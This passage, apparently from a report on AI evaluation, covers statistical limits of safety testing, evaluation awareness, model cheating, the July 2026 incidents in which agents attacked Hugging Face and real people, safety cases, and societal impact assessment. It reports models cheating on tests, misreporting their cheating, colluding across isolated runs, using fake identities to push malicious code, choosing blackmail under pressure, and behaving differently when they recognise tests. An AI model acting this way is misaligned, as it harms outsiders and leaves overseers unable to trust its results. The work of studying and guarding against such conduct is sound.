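(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

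After 1,000 runs without misbehavior, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. A model with that rate would misbehave about 30,000 times in 10 million runs. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Apollo Research's 20,000 clean runs give a much lower limit of 0.015 percent, which still allows 1,500 cases in 10 million runs. A tester would need 3 million clean runs to lower the limit to one in a million. Help Net Security reports a median cost of $168 for a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. At that price, 3 million runs would cost about $500 million. Short conversations cost far less, but they are a poor substitute for tasks that take an agent many hours.

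To plan a test, a public body can decide what rate of misbehaviour would be unacceptable and divide 3 by that rate to get the minimum number of runs. If one case in 10,000 would be too many, the test needs 30,000 runs without misbehaviour.

The formula is valid only if the grader notices every bad outcome. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles. The runs must also be a fair sample of the situations that matter. If a model misbehaves only when its target machine has shut down, and the test never includes a shutdown, more runs will lower the calculated limit without making the model any safer. The limit also does not hold in real use if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research found signs of such recognition in up to half of Astra's samples and declined to treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence of alignment.

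### The dispute over scheming research

*Lessons from a Chimp*, a July 2025 paper by Christopher Summerfield and co-authors, several of them at AISI, argues that research on scheming is repeating the mistakes of attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers had reported conversations with chimpanzees, but a later study of recordings found that Nim, one of the most famous, had largely copied signs his trainers had just made.

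Summerfield and co-authors saw similar weaknesses in studies of AI. Researchers relied on striking anecdotes, often without measuring how frequently the behaviour occurred. Many studies lacked a proper control condition, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had a hidden aim or was following cues in the prompt. Researchers also used words such as "scheming" or "pretending" to attribute human motives to a model before anyone had established that it had them.

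Each criticism has a reasonable reply. A single transcript can prove that a behaviour is possible, which may be enough for an early warning. A prompt that pushes a model towards a goal isn't necessarily artificial, because real users also give forceful instructions. Describing a model in mental terms can be useful shorthand if it helps people predict what the model will do. But none of these replies justifies a claim about how common a behaviour is or what causes it.

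Later work addresses some of the objections. Apollo Research compared thousands of runs with and without an explanation of the harm. AISI changed the statement of scope and recounted the attacks. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that other researchers could check its analysis. AISI's *Incident Report* also makes it harder to dismiss misbehaviour as a product of contrived prompts, because it describes agents that acted against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation.

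The criticism of language still applies, since Anthropic attributes "recklessness" and "biased reasoning" to its models. It defines both terms through observable behaviour, but readers may still take them as descriptions of a mind. The company found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. In OpenAI's simulation of Codex tasks, the monitor likewise found no action that belonged to a broader misaligned plan. Astra's false data labels are probably the closest case to scheming, because the model sometimes repeated the false claims to a human when Apollo Research asked follow-up questions. So far, there is much stronger evidence that models overstep limits to finish a task than that they secretly pursue their own aims.

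## When a test result misleads, and when a test does harm

A model that oversteps limits to finish a task may also do so when the task is a test. It may look for the answer instead of solving the problem, or attack computers that aren't part of the test. Testers need to know whether they can trust the result and whether the test is safe to run.

### Validity and reliability

A test is reliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives about the same result. It is valid for a particular conclusion if its result is good evidence for that conclusion. A test with a mistake in its answer key can be reliable, because it marks the same correct answer wrong every time, but its scores aren't a valid measure of ability.

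A test result can support one conclusion but not another. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, so the result is clearly repeatable. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the result doesn't apply to the public versions. The mistake in the router's configuration limits the result further. According to Help Net Security, it let the models disguise their connections as internal traffic and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The runs are therefore good evidence that Astra can take over this kind of network from the inside, but weaker evidence that it can break in from the outside.

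Tests of misalignment have the same problem. Anthropic once put models in a fictional company where they could avoid being replaced by blackmailing someone. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Lynch, a researcher on the study, describes closing off the models' other options until the harmful one was the best way to reach the goal, although a model could always accept being replaced. Evan Hubinger, another researcher on the study, stresses that Anthropic presented the finding as a result of stress-testing. The study is valid evidence that models can choose blackmail under pressure, but not of how often they would do so in ordinary use.

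Statistics can't close this gap, because a real company's network isn't a random draw from a set of tasks. If a model solves 60 percent of a random sample of tasks from a set, it will probably solve about 60 percent of the rest. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) accepts predictions of this kind but considers it unclear how well an ability carries over to a different context.

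### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run. A year later, Apollo Research found signs of it in up to half of GPT-6 Astra's samples. These figures come from different models and tests, so they don't form a trend, but evaluation awareness is no longer rare.

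A simple model gives an idea of how much this could distort a result. Suppose that a model recognises the test in a share a of runs and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves at a rate r in the others. The tester then measures a rate m:

m = (1 − a) × r, which gives r = m ÷ (1 − a)

The true rate is barely higher than the measured rate if the model recognises 2 percent of tests, about 1.26 times as high if it recognises 20.6 percent, twice as high if it recognises 50 percent, and 20 times as high if it recognises 95 percent.

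Testers can't simply apply this correction, because they rarely know a. They mostly count the runs in which the model writes that it suspects a test, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. The runs it recognises as tests may also differ from the others, for instance because their scenarios are more extreme.

It is hard to remove the clues that an agent could use to work out that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can find out who runs its environment can probably also tell that it is in a test.

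Testers can make scenarios more realistic by basing them on real work, as OpenAI did with its programming tasks. They can also monitor a model in real use and compare its behaviour with the test results. If the model behaves much worse in real use, the test was misleading. This comparison works best for minor misbehaviour, because severe misbehaviour should be too rare in real use to measure.

A model that recognises a test could also deliberately underperform. In other cases, this awareness makes a model look worse, for example if it attacks a target only because it knows the target is simulated.

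### Models that cheat

AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut that a task should not permit, by acting outside the task's scope or against its rules. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model it checked attempted to cheat in its cyber capability evaluations. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, lists the models as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4.

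The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the test software for the answer. In one case, where AISI had accidentally made the task impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system and set off a security alert. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI suspects that how a developer trains a model matters more than how capable the model is.

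If a model solves a task honestly in 40 of 100 runs, fails without cheating in 30, and gets the answer by cheating in the other 30, its score depends on how the tester counts the runs where it cheated.

| What the tester does with the 30 cheating runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | 40 of 100, or 40 percent |
| Leaves them out | 40 of 70, or 57 percent |
| Counts them as successes | 70 of 100, or 70 percent |

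METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task the model can complete about half the time, was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At the doubling time of 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's data, a 24-fold increase takes about 19 months.

How to count a run in which the model took a shortcut depends on the decision the result will inform. A company that wants to know whether a model can do a job honestly should count cheating as failure. A risk evaluator has to look at the shortcut itself, because real attackers don't follow rules. A run in which the model found an unplanned but realistic way into a network is evidence of a dangerous ability, whereas reading the answer from the scoring software is a shortcut that no real target offers.

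To detect cheating, AISI had a language model review each run's full record of reasoning and actions. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases of cheating that people had found. The monitor can still miss cases, so AISI treats the rates of cheating it measured as lower bounds.

Questioning the tested models was not a reliable alternative, because they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often contained nothing about cheating, and sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

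AISI therefore also has people review the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, none of those results involves successful cheating. The American centre, CAISI, built a tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. These checks slow testers down, and AISI worries that pressure to keep pace with faster releases could leave outside evaluators too little time to do them.

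### Faulty tasks and graders

A test can also mislead when the model does nothing wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, was a standard measure of programming ability until OpenAI audited it in February 2026. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models often failed and found that the automatic tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4 percent of them. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16 percent of the whole set, so a model that wrote only correct code could score as low as 84 percent.

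The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores. The two faults don't cancel out, because they affect different problems and probably different models. OpenAI sampled only problems that models tended to fail, so it couldn't estimate how often the tests accept wrong solutions. OpenAI has also audited the harder SWE-bench Pro.

An unsolvable task in a risk evaluation can be falsely reassuring, because the model's failure looks like a lack of ability. The simplest remedy is to have a person or program complete each task by the intended route before any model attempts it. AISI is adding such checks.

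Graders make mistakes too, and these matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of runs, and a grader catches 90 percent of those cases but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the good runs. It will flag

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 0.029

or 2.9 percent of all runs, almost three times the true rate. Only about 31 percent of its flags will be correct. If people check a sample of both flagged and unflagged runs, they can estimate the two error rates and correct the total:

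true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

AISI has developed several tools for these problems. Evaluators can use its statistical framework to estimate how reliable AI graders are while also answering the evaluation's main question. Inspect Scout helps them analyse transcripts, and Transect helps them follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.

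Another tool, optstop, continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops it where an estimate is precise or stable enough. This can save many runs. To estimate a success rate to within 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, a tester needs about 96 runs if the true rate is 50 percent but only about 35 if it is 90 percent. The tester must choose the stopping rule in advance, because someone who stops as soon as the result looks good will tend to report lucky results.

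### Tests that reach real people

Until 2026, the main worry about a bad evaluation was that it would mislead someone. That July, evaluations also led to attacks on outsiders.

METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that their main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

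AISI had its own incident later that month, while comparing an existing cyber range with a new one in 122 runs with seven models. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI found that in 10 of the runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

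In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. Its security monitoring covered its systems in general, so nobody was watching the runs as they happened. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions.

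The incident also made the results harder to interpret. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The usual formulas for margins of error assume that runs are independent, which was not true here. AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours. So the count of nine bad runs out of 43 is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would misbehave in a new test.

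AISI and Anthropic published separate follow-up investigations on 23 October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

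The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes one of the experiments. AISI gave the model a summary of its actions so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall. Other developers' models behaved similarly, though Mythos 5 was the most extreme.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 percent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. The 83 percent applies only to runs that have already reached that point, so the chance that a new run would end in an attack is much lower.

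XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training improved or because they recognized they were being tested. If they recognized the tests and behaved better for that reason, their results are weak evidence of how they would behave outside a test.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This advice is sensible because the targets in July were real and Mythos 5's reasons for treating such people as simulated were invalid.

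### The cost of secure test facilities

AISI resumed most of its testing around 1 October, about two months after the incident. By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they run, and changed how it designs tests. AISI reports that several of its teams worked on these changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

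In November the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for organisations that test agents that have reduced safeguards or can access tools and networks. It advises them to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its access, to issue login credentials that expire quickly, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards, which fits AISI's finding that clearer information did not stop Mythos 5.

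Cutting off internet access makes a test more secure but less realistic. A human attacker has the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. Testers can supply copies of the tools an agent needs or have another model simulate websites, as AISI did in its supply-chain tests of Astra. Both take extra work, and a simulated website can reveal to the model that it is being tested.

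Most of the expense comes before the first run. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as saying that models solved it "the first time we used it". If, for illustration, five engineers worked on it full-time at $200,000 a year each, their time alone would cost about $417,000, roughly 200 times the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs at the median price of $168 each. Several testers could spread these fixed costs by sharing a facility.

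AISI reduces the cost for others by giving away some of its software, including a toolkit for building sandboxes. It also created SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox.

Searching past runs for incidents adds to the cost of evaluation. After the break-ins during its misconfigured evaluations, Anthropic scanned transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. A university laboratory would struggle to pay for a review on that scale.

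### Safety cases and the absence of danger

David Krueger objects that tests can show danger but not safety, and this applies even to a valid test on a secure system. The objection is literally correct, but safety engineers don't need proof that harm is impossible. A safety case combines several kinds of evidence to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably small. AISI has worked on safety cases for AI since 2024, and in November of that year it published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber abilities.

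In an argument from inability, a developer can use a model's failed tests as evidence of an upper limit on its abilities. The developer lists the ways in which the model could cause a particular harm and divides each into the steps it requires. For each way, it then looks for at least one necessary step that the model can't perform. The test for that step should be easier than the real task, because a model that fails the easier version despite strong elicitation will very probably fail the real task too. The developer also leaves a margin for better tools and prompts.

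This argument no longer works once a model can perform every step, as the Astra models did in Zero Energy. The developer then must rely on other evidence, such as tests of safeguards, measurements of propensity, and monitoring that can stop a harmful action in time.

Combining these protections can reduce the risk a great deal, provided that they fail for different reasons. If each of three protections fails 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three fail together 0.1 percent of the time. But suppose there is also a 2 percent chance of a shared weakness that defeats all of them at once. The chance of complete failure is then

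0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1 percent, 21 times as high. Evaluation awareness is a plausible shared weakness, because a model that recognises tests could look harmless in the propensity tests and in the trials of the monitoring system alike.

A safety case also covers only the routes to harm that its authors thought of. In July, AISI had not anticipated that agents would use their internet access against real people. Assessors may also disagree about how much evidence is enough. Ziosi and colleagues say that scientists lack a stable consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI because the technology is changing so quickly.

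Evidence from real use can fill some of these gaps. Before deploying Mythos Preview as an agent inside the company, Anthropic ran a new 24-hour alignment review. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. The institute still considers pre-deployment tests necessary, but wants control to centre on gradual release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. A safety case would then have to justify only the next stage of a release, and the developer would have to revise it before the stage after that.

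## What a societal impact assessment of a deployed model should cover

A societal impact assessment is a structured study of how a deployed model affects people, groups and institutions. Developers can measure how often a model misbehaves by monitoring it after release, but it is harder to find out whether its users sleep worse, earn more or trust the news less.

### The model in use

The assessment should cover the model together with its users, the product around it and the institutions that rely on it. The same model can power a programming tool and a companion app that remembers its users' secrets and messages them every evening, but the companion app is much more likely to make someone emotionally dependent. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which factual errors may matter more in a news app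 than in one for creative writing.

Several other kinds of study overlap with a societal impact assessment. A chatbot that gives health advice shows how they differ.

| Study | Question about the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Model test | How many of a fixed set of medical questions does the model answer correctly? |
| Compliance audit | Did the company follow the rules that apply to it? |
| Data-protection assessment | Does the company's handling of health data endanger users' rights? |
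| Forecast | How many people will consult the chatbot before a doctor in five years' time? |
| Societal impact assessment | Do people who use the chatbot get treatment earlier or later than they otherwise would? |

A chatbot could answer medical questions better than most doctors and still delay treatment if worried people talk to it instead of making an appointment they need. Even a perfect audit wouldn't rule this out. Stelling and colleagues, who scored companies' safety frameworks, caution that the commitments in them may not reflect what the companies do.

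Before release, a forecast may be the best evidence available. Weidinger and colleagues recommend evaluating a system at several points in its life, because early evaluations are less accurate and later ones come when the system is harder to change.

### Two maps of social impact

There is no official list of the impacts an assessor should study. Many researchers start from one of two frameworks published in 2023.

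*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework that separates properties of the system from effects on people and society. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues brought together thirty experts from companies, universities, civil society and government, reviewed existing tests over the following year, and later revised the framework.

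"Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society" lists seven properties of the system: bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance, privacy, financial costs, environmental costs, and the labour of people who label data and moderate content. Testers can examine these before anyone has decided what the model is for. The paper also lists five kinds of effect on people and society, which depend more on how people use the model: trust and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and the wider ecosystem and environment.

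Each property is linked to at least one of these effects. For example, a model may split text in some languages into more tokens than the same text in English. If the provider charges by the token, speakers of those languages pay more for the same request. This becomes a social inequality if they have to use a worse tool as a result.

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide evaluation into capability, human interaction and systemic layers. For misinformation, a capability evaluation measures how often the model makes false statements, a human interaction evaluation tests whether people believe them, and a systemic evaluation examines whether false content weakens public knowledge or trust in shared media. The researchers name six areas of harm and want evaluators to examine each at all three layers. When they collected existing evaluations in October 2023, they found few beyond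 the capability layer, and 75 percent of all the evaluations concerned text.

They also propose that model developers be mainly responsible for assessing capability, companies that build applications for assessing human interaction, and governments and other outsiders for assessing systemic effects. The last task suits public bodies, which can follow effects over many years and may have access to public data.

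Both frameworks concentrate on harm and mention benefits only in passing. Solaiman and colleagues give much less guidance on measuring effects on society than on testing systems. For surveillance and weapons, they suggest counting deployments or devices sold, which they call a "brute force measure". They also recommend giving every category equal importance, which doesn't help an assessor who can study only three. None of Weidinger and colleagues' six areas of harm is specifically about the concentration of power, and neither framework has much on agents that work for hours without supervision.

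The frameworks work well together because one supplies topics and the other the levels at which to study them. An assessor interested in emotional reliance could test whether a chatbot discourages users from ending a conversation, study whether heavy users become lonelier, and track whether people across the country spend less time with friends.

### A working list of topics and indicators

The following list draws on both frameworks and adds benefits as a topic. It gives one measurable indicator for each topic, though a full assessment would need several.

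| Topic | Possible indicator |
|---|---|
| Who uses the model, and for what | Share of adults who use it each week, by age, income and purpose |
| Reliability for different groups and languages | Gap in correct answers between the best-served and worst-served language |
| Information quality and persuasion | Change in the share of users who hold a false belief after asking the model about it |
| Emotional reliance and mental health | Change in users' scores on a standard loneliness questionnaire over six months |
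| Work and income | Change in pay and employment in the occupations that use the model most, compared with others |
| Privacy | Share of people in a test sample whose private details an outsider can extract from the model |
| Crime | Share of investigated fraud cases in which the offender used the model |
| Concentration of power | Share of public bodies that could not replace the provider within three months |
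| Energy and water | Electricity and water used per request and in total, by region |
| Benefits | Time saved on a task without loss of quality, by group of users |

An assessment needs data on use to interpret most of the other indicators. A hundred reports of a chatbot encouraging self-harm would mean a much higher rate among one million users than among one billion. What people use the model for also matters, because a person who asks for recipes runs different risks from one who asks for help with depression.

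Averages can hide serious problems. If a model answers correctly 95 percent of the time for nine-tenths of its users and 70 percent of the time for the rest, its average is 92.5 percent. Solaiman and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group's results separately, with attention to the worst-served group. But the number of groups grows quickly when characteristics are combined. Five languages, five age bands, two sexes and four income levels make 200 groups. With 10,000 participants spread evenly, each group has 50 people, and a measured success rate of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so an assessor has to decide in advance which comparisons matter most.

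Collecting data on groups can also do harm. Weidinger and colleagues warn that measuring sensitive traits may put communities at risk, and that some people may not want researchers to study them at all. An assessor needs consent and a good reason for each personal question.

Some topics need two indicators because one alone would mislead. If a company halves the electricity its model uses per request while the number of requests triples, total consumption rises by 50 percent. For work, Solaiman and colleagues describe measuring productivity as earnings per minute, which reflects both speed and quality. But a worker can become more productive and later lose the job, so an assessor also has to track pay and employment. The assessment of work should also cover the people who label data for the model, including what they earn and whether they get psychological support after viewing traumatic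 material.

### Official templates

Governments and international organisations already have templates for assessing AI systems.

| Template | Who uses it | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (EU) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | A particular high-risk use of an AI system |
| Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Canada) | Federal departments | An administrative decision that software makes or helps to make |
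| HUDERIA (Council of Europe) | Any government or organisation that chooses to | Risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law |

The EU template comes from Article 27 of the AI Act. The article excludes the use of AI in critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*. As originally adopted, it requires an organisation to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. The organisation must also identify the groups likely to be affected and the harm they might suffer, and explain how people will supervise the system and what will happen if something goes wrong.

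This duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendments moved the obligations for this class of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 27 covers systems in that class, so its assessments should become compulsory then. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that the amendments also relaxed the assessment requirements.

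Canada's template is a questionnaire about the planned system, the decision, the data and the people affected. The resulting score places the system at one of four impact levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels. HUDERIA, which the Council of Europe's AI committee adopted in November 2024, is voluntary guidance. Its users analyse the context, consult people who might be affected, judge how severe and likely the harms are, and plan how to reduce them.

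All three work best when an organisation knows what it will use the system for. A hospital that wants to rank patients by urgency can say who its patients are and how a wrong ranking would affect them. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't answer these questions once for everyone, because its users might want tax advice, a poem or companionship. Ziosi and colleagues explain that risk management normally starts with a system's intended use, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature for frontier systems, whose abilities depend on prompts and connected tools.

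Article 27 is also limited because it gives the assessment to the organisation that uses the system. If 500 local councils use the same model to check benefit claims, each may find a small risk of error, but nobody has to assess what happens if all 500 wrongly reject the same kind of claimant. The article also probably doesn't cover most companion apps, which are neither public services nor one of the high-risk uses listed in the Act. Canada's questionnaire leaves them out too, because they make no administrative decisions.

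HUDERIA is the most adaptable of the three, partly because it includes effects on democracy, which may not harm any identifiable person. It still needs a defined context. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that evaluators of general-purpose systems choose hypothetical uses, start with the riskiest, and follow the steps a user would take. After release, an assessor can replace the hypothetical uses with the most common and most dangerous real ones. Effects that cut across uses, such as total energy consumption and dependence on one provider, need a separate study.

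### What developers and outsiders report

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measured how well existing evaluations cover Solaiman and colleagues' seven system properties. They collected 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 sources from after release, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. They scored each source on each property, where 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the results. They also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models.

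Developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average, and outside evaluations scored 2.64. The method probably exaggerates this gap, because the researchers searched for outside studies by topic. A study of bias could score highly for covering bias alone, while a developer's report received a zero for every topic it omitted. Still, people who rely on a developer's report will find little about most social impacts.

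Coverage was best for sensitive content, such as hate speech. One interviewee said companies focus on toxicity because they fear for their reputation. Only 15 of the 186 developers' reports (about 8 percent) covered the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content, and outsiders reported almost nothing about them.

Environmental reporting declined sharply. The four models in the sample from the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 on this topic, while the 11 from the same quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. One interviewee said companies keep quiet because the environment has become "a touchy subject". Reporting on bias also fell, which another interviewee blamed on the political climate, although the average rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025. The mix of companies changes from quarter to quarter, so comparisons within one company are more convincing.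 Meta reported on bias in detail for its first two Llama models and only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample.

More outside research would not fill all of these gaps. A university can test a model for bias through the public interface, but it needs information from the company to measure a data centre's electricity use or find out what a contractor pays its workers. Reuel and colleagues therefore call for rules that require developers to disclose such facts, as well as support for independent evaluators.

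The scores measure how much detail a report contains, not whether the evaluation was sound. The study also leaves out Solaiman and colleagues' five kinds of effect on people and society because these depend on how people use a model, so a developer could score 3 on all seven properties without studying any users.

### Whether to count benefits

Solaiman and colleagues define social impact with a focus on harm. Risk-management standards differ on whether risk covers only harm. Ziosi and colleagues explain that ISO 31000, a general standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so it includes opportunities, whereas ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide, covers only harm. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to Guide 51 because their main concern is protecting people.

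An assessment can reasonably leave out benefits because companies already spend a great deal on advertising them, and because a large total benefit can seem to excuse serious harm to a few people. If a million users save an hour each and a hundred suffer severe mental illness, a single net figure doesn't show who was harmed. Solaiman and colleagues insist that no evaluation can justify an application that violates people's rights.

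A government that looks only at harm may take away something people need. A chatbot that makes some users more isolated could also help others who can't afford a therapist. If the assessment records only the isolation, a ban will seem to have no downside. An assessor should therefore measure benefits to the same standard of evidence as harms, report them separately, and identify who receives each. Whether the benefits outweigh the harms is a political decision, which the assessor can inform but shouldn't make alone.

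### Political bias and other contested values

Political bias is harder to measure than electricity use because people disagree about what makes a model biased. An assessor could ask whether the model refuses requests from the left and the right equally often, whether supporters of each party consider its summary of their views fair, or whether using it changes how people vote. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. A model that refuses every political question treats both sides equally in its refusals, but it doesn't help anyone understand an election.

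Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat such problems as a challenge for social science. They want people with different perspectives to debate what a concept means, and they separate that debate from the design of the test. If the two are mixed, a political disagreement can look like a technical dispute over which questions to ask.

A careless definition can make a test meaningless. Weidinger and colleagues mention a measure of harmful stereotypes that included innocuous associations, such as "Norwegian" with "salmon". They argue that no evaluation is neutral, because someone has to choose what to measure and what result is acceptable. For those choices to be legitimate, they should be made by a suitable body or process, such as an expert group, a democratic institution or a fair public deliberation.

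Leaving political bias out of an assessment is a value judgement too. A government that pays for the assessment has an interest in how models describe its record, so it should not define political bias alone. A panel with members from several parties could agree on a few competing measures before anyone sees the results, and the assessor could then publish the results for every measure.

### One model or the whole market

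Many of the effects on the working list come from AI models in general, and it may be impossible to assign a share to each model. In principle, one model's effect is the difference between the world with it and a world missing only that model, where many of its users would switch to a rival.

Suppose that 10 percent of adults rely on chatbots for emotional support, and that 60 percent of them use the same product. If that product disappeared and nine in ten of its users moved to another, the share of adults who rely on chatbots would fall from 10 to 9.4 percent. If every product had the same rate of switching, the effects of removing each one separately would add up to one percentage point, but removing them all at once would lower the share by ten.

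The small figure is correct for a company asking what would change if it withdrew its product, but not for a government asking whether chatbots are changing how people cope with distress. Every company could also use it as an excuse, by arguing that its users would only go elsewhere.

Assessors can still isolate some effects of a single product. They can compare its answers in different languages, test whether it leaks private information, measure its energy use, or study what happens when the company makes it more affectionate. Effects on employment, crime and trust in the news are much harder to attribute to one product. Weidinger and colleagues observe that some harms are difficult to trace even in hindsight, and cite the link between social media and eating disorders among teenagers, which people suspected long before there was evidence for it. A public body would do better to study these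 wider effects across the whole market, and such a study can also continue when the models in it go out of date.

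## How a societal impact assessment is carried out

Nobody can observe what a society would be like without chatbots, so an assessor measuring their effects has to find a substitute for comparison, such as people who don't use chatbots, users before they started, or a place where chatbots arrived later.

### The steps

Suppose that a health ministry is considering a legal limit on teenagers' use of companion apps.

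| Step | What the ministry does |
|---|---|
| Set the question and the decision | Asks whether the apps make teenagers lonelier, and states what result would justify a limit |
| Consult those affected | Asks teenagers, parents and teachers what effects they have noticed |
| Fix a baseline | Measures loneliness before teenagers start using an app, and decides whether to compare the apps with no app or with social media |
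| Choose indicators | Picks a standard loneliness questionnaire and hours of sleep |
| Collect data | Surveys 3,000 teenagers every six months and asks for records of their use |
| Estimate what would have happened without the apps | Compares users with similar teenagers who don't use them |
| Publish | Releases the method, all the results and as much of the data as privacy allows |
| Repeat | Runs the study again when the apps or their users have changed |

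Mistakes in the early steps are the hardest to correct. Ziosi and colleagues explain that planning determines which impacts get attention, whom the assessor consults and how success is measured. If the ministry asks only about loneliness, it may never learn that teenagers sleep less. And if half of the teenagers already use an app when the study begins, the ministry can no longer measure how that half were doing before they started.

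Researchers can also publicly register their indicators and planned analysis before they collect any data, because chance alone can produce striking results. If the apps had no effect and the ministry tested 20 unrelated indicators, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent.

### Records of use

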